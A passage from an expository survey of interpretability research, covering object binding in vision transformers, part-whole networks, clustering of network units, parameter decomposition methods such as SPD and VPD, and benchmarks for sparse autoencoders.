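Suppose a photograph shows two cars with a loose wheel on the ground between them. A feature dictionary can list the properties present at each patch, such as "wheel" or "car door", and a segmentation can group the patches that go together without identifying what any group is. Neither alone can show that a wheel belongs to a particular car, but the two together could, because an attached wheel would be in the same group as that car's doors, while the loose wheel would have its own group. Treating the attached wheel as an object too would also require a finer segmentation inside the first.

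This is a case of the binding problem. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much of this problem a model's activations solve. They made images from eight colours and eight shapes, which allow 64 objects. Each image used six colours and six shapes and contained 18 of the 36 objects these could form. In their test set, specifying which objects an image contained took 39.9 bits on average. Knowing which colours and shapes it used provided 7.0 of these bits.

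If O is the list of objects and Z is the model's representation, the binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z (39.9 bits), and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which they estimated by training probes.

In tests on DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without labels, the best probe on the single token that summarises the image recovered 48.5% of the binding information, which specifies which properties go together. A probe that could attend to different patches recovered 92.2% from all the patch activations. Much more of this information is therefore accessible from the patches than from the summary token.

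Linear probes on the summary token recovered only 5.7 bits. According to Huang and colleagues, all but 0.3 of these came from knowing which colours and shapes were present. That figure relies on a stronger, quadratic probe to estimate the colour and shape information. Using the linear probe's own estimate would leave about 3.1 bits, still far less than the 32.9 bits that the colours and shapes leave undetermined. An SAE encoder also takes a linear reading of an activation before it applies a threshold, so an SAE trained on summary tokens may find "red" and "circle" much more easily than "red circle". These measurements of what a probe can recover don't show what the model uses.

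### Patches of the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested directly whether models encode which patches belong to the same object. They trained probes on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The most successful probe estimates the probability that patches with activations x and y share an object as

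σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability, and training sets the matrix W and the number b.

The probe multiplies the two activations because adding them cannot, in general, distinguish two patches of the same object from patches of different objects. Suppose one number in each activation marks the object, with +1 on the left car and −1 on the right car. Two patches of the same car add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different cars add up to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates the cases. Their products are 1 for the same car and −1 for different cars. In the experiment, quadratic probes did much better than linear ones.

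The table shows the best accuracy over all layers for the large version of each model.

| Model | Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | Similar outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised | ImageNet class labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Always answering "different objects" is correct for 72.6% of pairs, and a threshold on the distance between DINOv2 embeddings is correct for 77.2%. The signal is therefore strong in DINOv2 but weak in MAE. All four models have a similar architecture, so the difference probably comes from training.

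Li and colleagues also made an image with two identical red cars, a similar red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe distinguished the two identical cars from each other. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the cars as one object. The choice of layer therefore affects whether a researcher finds individual objects or only their class.

Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 relies on this binding signal by shuffling the part of each layer-18 activation that the probe reads among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the shuffled activations. The average IoU for separate objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the error on DINOv2's own training task rose. Shuffling a random part of the same size would show how much of this effect is specific to binding. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between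 binding and performance on other tasks.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, finds that the overall accuracy hides large differences between pairs. In DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the probability of correctly joining two patches of one object fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. A curve of the form

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

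fitted this decline well, with d as the distance between the patches, λ about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. Some decline is unsurprising, since nearby patches tend to look alike. But it means that the signal often fails to hold a large object together. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance. In the photograph with two cars, the probe could therefore group a wheel of one car with the other car.

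Singal also used ADE20K's part labels. The probe joined a part to its whole, such as a handle to a mug, as often as it joined two patches within the whole. So the signal groups the handle with the mug, but it doesn't mark the handle as an object inside another object.

Some of the signal comes from the outlines of objects. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained probes on images of two identical blobs, then broke up the outlines by rotating or moving the patches. Accuracy usually fell but stayed well above chance. They also found attention heads that attend more strongly between neighbouring patches when a curve continues from one to the other. Replacing the outputs of five such heads with their average often reduced the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. This is causal evidence that following contours helps form the signal, at least for simple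 shapes.

### Different parts of one person

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls much more strictly for distance and class. It compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs that span two objects of the same class in the same image. Both sets contain the same number of pairs at each distance and direction, so neither class nor distance is enough to tell the two sets apart.

The study looks inside attention heads. In a head, each patch has a query, which the head compares with the key of every patch to set attention weights. The head then returns an average of the patches' values, weighted by those attention weights. In all eight models tested, queries, keys and attention weights separated individual objects better than the values or the ordinary patch activations. The values were better at preserving the object's class. Much of the information about which individual object a patch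 belongs to is therefore in how the head distributes attention across patches.

The paper computes an "attention address" for each patch, which is the average of the positions the patch attends to, weighted by attention. If half of a patch's attention goes to column 2 and half to column 6, its address is in column 4. Patches of one object tend to have similar addresses, even when they look different.

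One experiment comes close to testing whether a model represents which object a part belongs to, such as which car a wheel belongs to. It used 215 photographs with several people and compared patches from different body parts, such as a head and a torso. Half the pairs came from the same person and half from two different people. The table shows how often a same-person pair scored as more similar than a different-person pair in one attention head of DINOv2, where 0.5 is chance.

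| What the test compares | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary patch activations | 0.651 |
| Values | 0.720 |
| Queries | 0.856 |
| Attention addresses | 0.935 |
| Full attention patterns | 0.945 |

The address has only two numbers but does almost as well as the full attention pattern. The low score for ordinary activations suggests that comparing them only by general similarity, as many clustering methods do, misses much of this information. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because their probe learns which combinations of entries matter, whereas this test compares activations by cosine similarity.

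The addresses also follow individual objects when the objects look the same. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a scene and moved one, its address moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the other's moved by 0.98.

To test what controls where an attention head reads, researchers edited the part of a query that determines which area of the image it favours, regardless of what that area contains. They replaced this part of the query for a patch on person A with the same part from a patch on person B. The patch's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while random edits of the same size left it at −0.49. Heads in later layers still favoured A, so the edit changed where one head read without making the model treat the patch as part of B.

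Clustering patches by this part of the query also separated repeated objects much better than clustering DINOv2's final activations. Agreement with the true grouping was 0.615, compared with 0.289 for the final activations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score covers only patches on labelled objects, and the method split the background into fragments. The method also gives only one level of grouping, so a person's head and torso share an address that doesn't identify the head as the part and the person as the whole.

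### Networks built to form part-whole trees

Researchers can also design a network to produce part-whole structure, rather than look for it in an ordinary network. *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) presents Agglomerator, an image classifier based on Hinton's GLOM proposal. GLOM represents the tree of parts and wholes as nested islands of near-identical vectors.

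Agglomerator keeps GLOM's stack of vectors for each patch, called a column, and updates the vectors by the same kind of weighted average, with weights learned in training. For a patch on a dog's ear, the levels of the column might represent the ear, the head and the dog.

The network first learns to give images of the same class similar representations, and then a classifier learns to name the class. Neither step uses outlines of parts. Garau and colleagues report that the network matches or exceeds the accuracy of existing methods with fewer parameters on several small datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR's small photographs. They describe their system as fully working, but four years later Modi and Rawat still considered an implementation of GLOM elusive.

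The accuracy shows that a network with this structure can classify images, but it is weak evidence that the islands match real parts. The datasets label whole images, so a network could score well even if its islands ignore the boundary between an ear and a head. Most of the images also contain only one main object, so all the columns can agree at the top level without the network separating one dog's patches from another's.

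Garau and colleagues also report that the network arranges its classes by meaning, with animals in one area and vehicles in another. This arrangement is closer to a hierarchy of kinds than of parts, and it could appear even if the levels within each column did not represent parts. Testing the part-whole tree would require images with several objects of the same class, such as dogs, and outlines of their parts. If the network represents the tree, the ear and head islands should match the outlines, and each head island should fall inside the island of the dog it belongs to.

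## Splitting the network itself into modules and weight components

Dictionaries, regions and image segments all divide activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Researchers can also divide the network itself. Some group its units into modules. Others write its weights as a sum of components, so that one unit can take part in several components. Both approaches allow many possible divisions, so researchers need a reason to prefer one.

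### Grouping units

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, arranged the hidden units of small networks in a tree. The method describes each unit by a list of correlations, one with every input and one with every output. Two units with exactly opposite lists count as having the same role, so the method flips signs to make the lists agree as well as possible. It then starts with each unit in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups, always choosing the cheapest merge. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ units and their average lists are m₁ and m₂, merging them costs

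n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

One of the networks recognised handwritten digits. Its tree had four groups near the top, one of which correlated with the outputs for "2" and "6". That group split into three smaller groups, and one of those split into two. One of these two had almost the same role as the group it came from, while the other had no correlation above 0.2 with any output. That level of the tree seems mostly to have separated units that mattered for the answer from units that didn't.

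This merging procedure returns a tree for any set of units, even in an untrained network. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which merging rule gives the best account of a network. The digit images had 14 × 14 pixels, so each unit's list contained 196 correlations with inputs and only ten with outputs. The inputs could easily dominate the grouping. A correlation with an output also doesn't show that the unit affects that output. For example, a unit that detects loops would correlate with "9" even if it had no effect on later layers.

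Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used only the weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, with the weight's absolute value as the link's strength. They then looked for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Their measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

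W(X) is the total strength of the links that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), adds up the strengths of all the links at each neuron in the group, so it counts links inside the group twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

Suppose a network has neurons a₁ and a₂ in one layer and b₁ and b₂ in the next. The links a₁–b₁ and a₂–b₂ have strength 4, and the links a₁–b₂ and a₂–b₁ have strength 1. If a₁ is grouped with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, the links leaving each group have a total strength of 2 and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6.

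A low n-cut could come from having a few large weights among many small ones, however they are arranged. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. In the small example, the two strong links can be placed in six ways. Two of these give an n-cut of 0.4. In the other four, both strong links meet at the same neuron, and the best n-cut is about 1.10. A real network has so many weights that a shuffled version is unlikely to match the original's n-cut by chance. So if the original has a lower n-cut than almost all of its shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible.

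They tested small image classifiers after pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero. With ten groups, every network trained on handwritten digits had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled versions. But the effect was small. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability that a link drawn from a random group leaves that group, with stronger links more likely to be drawn. This probability was about 71% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled ones. In networks trained with dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training, it was 67%, compared with 74% after shuffling. So even in the clearest cases, most connection strength was between groups.

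The result also depended on the number of groups and the type of network. With two groups, no network trained on digits or clothing was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions. The large ImageNet classifiers tested were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were typically more clusterable than their shuffled versions only when training included both dropout and pruning.

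Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images with two digits side by side. In one version the digits matched, and the network had to name them. In another they could differ, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing each half separately. The networks that learned sums had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts weren't lower overall. This gives the idea some support, but it doesn't show that one group of neurons read the left digit and another the right, because the n-cut doesn't measure what the neurons do.

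### Why separate wiring need not mean separate functions

Two groups of units can share important information through only a few connections. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) cite Béna and Goodman (2021), who found that even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always keep their functions separate. Lange and colleagues add that distinct functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene. A network could therefore perform two functions without a clean boundary between them.

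They grouped units by function instead, which requires deciding when two units do the same thing. Upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs. One uses the covariance of the units' activity across the dataset, and another compares how sensitive they are to small changes in each input. Downstream measures compare what units affect. One uses their influence on the network's last layer, and another measures how much one unit's effect on the training loss depends on the other's activity.

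For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score. The score is the share of all similarity that falls within groups, minus the share expected by chance. Suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 4 within each pair and 1 between units from different pairs. Similarity within the pairs adds up to 8 out of a total of 12, or two thirds. The share expected by chance is one half, so the score is one sixth.

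In small, fully connected networks, Lange and colleagues found that the upstream measures usually agreed with each other about the groups, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. For example, two units in a digit classifier might both respond to a loop at the top of the image, with one raising the score for "9" and the other lowering the score for "1". An upstream measure would group them, while a downstream measure could separate them. If one unit detected a loop and another a straight stem, but both raised the score for "9", a downstream measure would group them and an upstream measure could separate them. Neither grouping is wrong, so there may be no single set of functional modules to find. Watanabe's lists combine both kinds of information, which hides the disagreement.

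Polysemantic neurons are also a problem for grouping units, because each neuron has to go in a single group. Splitting the weights avoids this problem, because it can divide each weight between functions.

### Weights as a sum of parts

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which appeared earlier, has many exact splits. Parameter decomposition chooses between them by asking which split needs the fewest parts on each input. Suppose the matrix only ever receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. One of the earlier splits used these two parts:

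- rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, −1) into zero
- rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which turns (1, 1) into zero and leaves (1, −1) unchanged

Each input needs only one part. The earlier split into a matrix of ones and the identity matrix needs both parts for (1, 1). But if the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), splitting the matrix into its two columns would be best. The best split therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

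Braun and colleagues proposed the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each APD component has the same shape as the entire network. On each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network with only the k most important ones. Training pushes this reduced network to match the original network and the components to add up to the original weights. It also pushes each component to have low rank, which roughly means that the component does few things at once.

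*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. Every component takes as much memory as the network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the results are poor if k is slightly too high or too low. Gradients are often a bad guide to the effect of removing a component.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent reads one direction, v, from the activation and writes in one direction, u, so it maps an activation x to (v·x)u. Both parts in the example above are rank-one. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

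SPD also replaces k with a measure called causal importance. A subcomponent's importance g on an input is 0 if one could remove any amount of it without changing the network's output, and 1 if none of it can go. Small trained networks predict g. To check the predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be off, on or somewhere in between.

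The training loss has four terms. One keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. Two compare the masked network's output with the original network's, one with masks on all the matrices and the other with masks on one matrix at a time. The last term penalises high importance, because otherwise the method could mark everything as essential. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms, including in two networks that were too hard to decompose with APD.

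### Adversarial ablation

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that language model decompositions trained only on random masks could fail badly when an optimiser chose the masks. For some of those masks, the reconstruction was worse than random.

For example, suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents affect some output, half raising it by 0.01 and half lowering it by 0.01. With all of them on or all of them off, the effects sum to zero. Random masks typically change the output by only about 0.09, because most of the effects still cancel. An adversary that removes only the 500 negative ones raises the output by 5.

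Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, since the acronym APD was taken) trains against such choices. On each training step, an optimiser adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible, while the subcomponents and their importances adjust to limit the damage. The optimiser keeps its masks from one step to the next, so it doesn't have to begin its search again each time. VPD has five losses:

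| Loss | What it penalises |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen to cause them |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs |
| Delta-L2 | The gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

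The method treats the remaining gap as an extra component with an importance of zero, so the parts always add up exactly to the network.

The frequency loss discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Two rank-one matrices that read or write in the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix, and the importance loss does not favor separating them if they are never important at the same time. The frequency loss is roughly f·log₂(1 + f) for a subcomponent that is important f times in a batch. A subcomponent that is important 100 times has a loss of about 666, while two that are important 50 times each have a combined loss of about 567.

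An adversary can also be too strong. If a network stores many computations in superposition, the ones it isn't using still add a little noise. Even if the decomposition were correct, an adversary could shift the output on any given input by keeping the noise that pushes it one way and removing the rest, as in the calculation above. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. This makes it harder for the adversary to exploit noise in a single text and easier for it to find faults that affect many texts.

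Predicting importance takes a lot of compute. VPD does this with a single transformer that reads all of the network's activations. Based on the dimensions listed in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model under study.

### Why splitting should not pay

Feature splitting can lower an SAE's loss, but VPD should gain nothing from splitting weights in the same way. Suppose a network multiplies some number by 2, whatever the language of the text. A decomposition might split this weight into a "French" part of 2, an "English" part of 2, and a leftover part of −2, which add up to 2 as required. On French text, the decomposition marks only the French part as important.

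| Parts that are on for French text | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 2 |
| French | 2 |
| French and English | 4 |
| French and leftover | 0 |

This decomposition would pass if researchers tested only the full sum and the important part alone, but it fails when they allow every combination of the other parts. Splitting the weight into 1 + 1 would pass, but both parts would be important on every input, and the method penalizes this more than a single part with weight 2.

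The same requirement lets explanations be combined. If one set of parts explains the answer to one prompt and another set explains the answer to a second, the two sets together should still give both answers. Earlier methods that learned a mask to find the part of a network used for a task don't guarantee this. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, those methods use the mask directly as the ablation, so their results are unlikely to hold when the parts they leave out are only partly removed.

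Feature absorption is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, 75 inputs had activation p and 25 had p + c. Suppose a weight matrix turns p into a and c into b. Two pairs of rank-one parts both add up to this matrix:

| Pair | Parts | Needed on p | Needed on p + c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | Read p and write a; read c and write b | p part | Both |
| Absorbing | Read p − c and write a; read c and write a + b | p − c part | c part |

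In the absorbing pair, the unneeded part outputs exactly zero, so no mask on it can change the result. The absorbing pair needs 100 uses over the 100 inputs, compared with 125 for the separate pair, and has both a lower importance loss and a lower frequency loss.

The trick works only if p and c always appear in the same proportion. On p + 2c, the part that reads p − c would output −a instead of zero, so the network would need both parts again. An SAE's encoder would also compute a negative value on this input, but ReLU would set it to zero, so the parent latent would stay off. Since the strengths of real features vary, weight components should be less prone to absorption than SAE latents. Absorption can still happen, though, and counting the parts wouldn't reveal it because both pairs have two.

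### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 had an average importance above one millionth, and about 205 had an importance above zero on a given token. Storing all 38,912 takes about 121 million numbers, compared with more than a trillion for the same number of APD components.

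The table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents are on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents | Loss | Compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
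| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents marked as important are enough for a working model, but a noticeably worse one. Randomly masking the others gives a lower loss than removing them completely, so together they still contribute something useful. The figure for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary was 10%, but that dictionary replaced only one layer's activations, while VPD replaced weights throughout its model. The comparison is also rough because the two models differ greatly in size and training.

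Adversarial masks do much more damage. The table shows how far the model's predictions move from the original's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical.

| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So with 160 steps or more, an adversary that changes only supposedly unneeded weights can make the model far worse than guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better decomposition could be substantially more robust, though they don't want complete robustness, because of the noise from superposition. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, so it is unclear whether the failure at 160 steps reflects harmless noise or real faults in the decomposition.

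To test for splitting, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 9,972 because this count required a subcomponent to activate at least once in a million tokens.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Transcoders, a kind of feature dictionary, used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. Unlike those dictionaries, VPD therefore doesn't use extra subcomponents to divide the network into narrower parts.

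The parts that VPD finds can vary between runs even when their number is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 with their usual training, but 0.44 when trained on the model's final output.

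This weakens another part of the splitting test, in which 2.7% of the write directions in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest run, compared with 57% for the transcoders. The test also counts a direction as unsplit if it has no close match (the threshold was 0.5). Many VPD subcomponents may have had none, so the number of parts in use is better evidence.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network might have a space of equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of parts. If so, two runs of a decomposition method could produce different parts without either being wrong, but a researcher could not treat the parts from one run as the network's only natural units.

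### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder learns a dictionary of features that predicts a layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder can replace one of the network's MLP layers, which process each token separately, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. A VPD reconstruction keeps the original architecture and uses only part of the network's weights.

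When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This held whether they counted active parts per weight matrix, per layer, or by the number of parameters involved. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too, and VPD had no general advantage over these.

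The remaining difference was in how the methods perform under new conditions. Each replacement layer can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. The table shows how much the model's loss rose for VPD and for per-layer transcoders trained in different ways.

| Method | Test like its training | Different test |
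| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's training matches none of the tests exactly, so the table gives its range over all of them. The transcoders can do better than VPD when the test matches their training, but they lose much more when it doesn't. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each layer does. These results are good evidence that VPD's parts depend less on training conditions than the transcoders do, but they don't show that VPD's parts describe the model more accurately in normal use.

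They also compared how coherent the parts are by giving a language model several texts that activate the same subcomponent or latent, plus one that doesn't, and asking it to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than those trained on the final output, but only when the test ignored importances below 0.1, which greatly improved its score.

### Functions spread across attention heads

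Some modules, such as attention heads, are built into the architecture. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, and researchers usually study attention one head at a time. A VPD subcomponent, however, can span all the heads in its layer. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every subcomponent of the query and key matrices had some weight in several heads.

This could have been an accident of the method, so they tested it on a simple behaviour, attending to the previous token. One head in the layer does this most strongly, and people would normally call it the "previous token head". VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that, in several heads, interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Removing only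 the interaction between the query and key subcomponents also destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

So this function spans more than one of the architecture's modules, and dividing the network into heads would have split it. However, the two subcomponents aren't typical. They are important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so assuming that each input needs only a few parts does little to help identify them.

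Another example shows how much simple ablations can miss. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could make the same prediction. With all the others turned fully off, 14 were enough, but this set failed completely under adversarial masks. Searching with adversarial masks gave much larger sets, such as 162 subcomponents for predicting a bracket immediately after "u".

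The larger set for the original prompt included subcomponents that carry information from the opening bracket through the second attention layer. When the researchers removed those subcomponents from the full model at the last token, the probability of a closing bracket fell to 0.015. Removing them from the reduced network, where everything outside the set was turned off, had almost no effect, so the simple test would have suggested that the model didn't need them.

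Splitting weights into parts also lets researchers edit a model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model produces ":o" where it would have produced emoticons such as ":)". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They had also chosen this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

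### From subcomponents to components

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, while a mechanism may need several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed a way to cluster subcomponents into full parameter components, which can span the whole network. It starts with each subcomponent on its own and merges groups to reduce the cost of describing what the network uses:

cost = Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α·rᵢ), with the sum running over all k groups

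Here sᵢ is the number of times group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is. The log₂ k term is the number of bits needed to specify one of k groups, so merging subcomponents that usually work together reduces the total by leaving fewer groups to specify. The other term penalizes large groups, because a person has to examine every member whenever the group is important.

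The researcher chooses α, which sets how readily groups merge. Take two subcomponents that are important equally often, and let q be the share of those times when the other is important too. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < (q/(1 − q)) × (log₂ k)/2

With 10,000 groups and an α of 6.6, the clustering merges pairs that are important together more than half the time. If α is raised to 60, it merges only pairs that are important together more than about 90% of the time. The clustering can therefore return many small components or a few large ones depending on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune carefully.

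The method also compares importance only on the same token. Attention often links a query on one token with a key on another, so the two halves of the mechanism might never be important on the same token. The clustering would then leave them in separate components, even though neither is useful without the other.

Some of the components make sense. For example, one contains a subcomponent from the second attention layer and two from the third, and all three are important mainly on opening angle brackets. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clustering in their analyses, because most single subcomponents were already easy to interpret. Components were also only slightly more consistent across runs, with an average similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for single subcomponents. These results give little reason to think that the components are a separate level of organisation in the network.

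Even if they were, the nesting would be of parts within a whole. The bracket example also contains something closer to a kind-of relation. On the opening angle bracket, the second attention layer uses three subcomponents that respond specifically to angle brackets, one that responds to opening brackets more generally, and two that respond to a wider range of delimiters, including commas. The general and specific subcomponents are active together, unlike the latents in an SAE with absorption. But VPD stores them in a flat list, and clustering could at most group them together, without recording which is more general.

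## Testing whether the parts are real

Watanabe's clustering returns a tree of modules even for an untrained network, and an SAE returns as many latents as the researcher specifies. The fact that a method returns parts is therefore no evidence that the network has them. Researchers have developed further tests, mostly for SAEs, but many also apply to regions and weight components.

### Reconstruction

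The parts should at least add up to something close to the original. One measure is variance explained, the share of the activations' spread that the reconstruction captures. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, express this as a score called loss recovered:

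loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (12.5 − 2.7)/(12.5 − 2.5), or 0.98. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. A small rise in loss can also be equivalent to removing most of the model's training compute, as it was with VPD.

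Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the parts are real. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly when it uses all its components. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests over the usual range of sparsity.

### Predicting when a part fires

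If a part is meaningful, a person or a language model should be able to describe what it responds to. In SAEBench, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages make the latent fire. Ten are random, and four come from text where the latent fires. The score is the share of correct predictions.

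If the latent does not activate on the random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured 0.84 for a Gemma Scope SAE, so the descriptions help the judge less than the raw score suggests.

Descriptions that are too broad can also pass the test. "Sport" would pass for a latent that fires only on rugby, because few random passages mention any sport. If a latent fires on words starting with S but not on "short", 14 passages would rarely reveal the exception. Even a description that perfectly predicts when a latent fires doesn't show whether the model uses that latent.

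### Concepts with known labels

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. For each of the 35 labelled concepts in the probing test described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues pick the latent whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, and train a classifier on that latent alone. High accuracy suggests that the SAE isolated the concept without seeing any labels. For every SAE they tested, these classifiers clearly beat ones trained on a single entry of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which had an average accuracy of 0.65.

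With one latent per concept, the test examines at most 35 of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary. A latent can also score well by tracking something correlated with the label, such as gender in biographies of nurses.

Some SAEBench scores are also too noisy to separate similar SAEs. Chanin repeated each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. On one-latent probing, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.035 for a single run of each to reliably separate them. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, lowers this threshold to 0.004. The threshold was 0.083 on the single-class concept-erasure test with 50 latents deleted, where the average score was only 0.094.

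Worse, the audit found that when researchers deleted 500 latents, scores on both of SAEBench's concept-erasure tests fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. With ten latents deleted, the score for removing a spurious concept still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had some of their clearest leads on these two tests, so those leads are weaker evidence than they seemed. The audit did not examine the absorption measure.

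### Swapping a variable between two inputs

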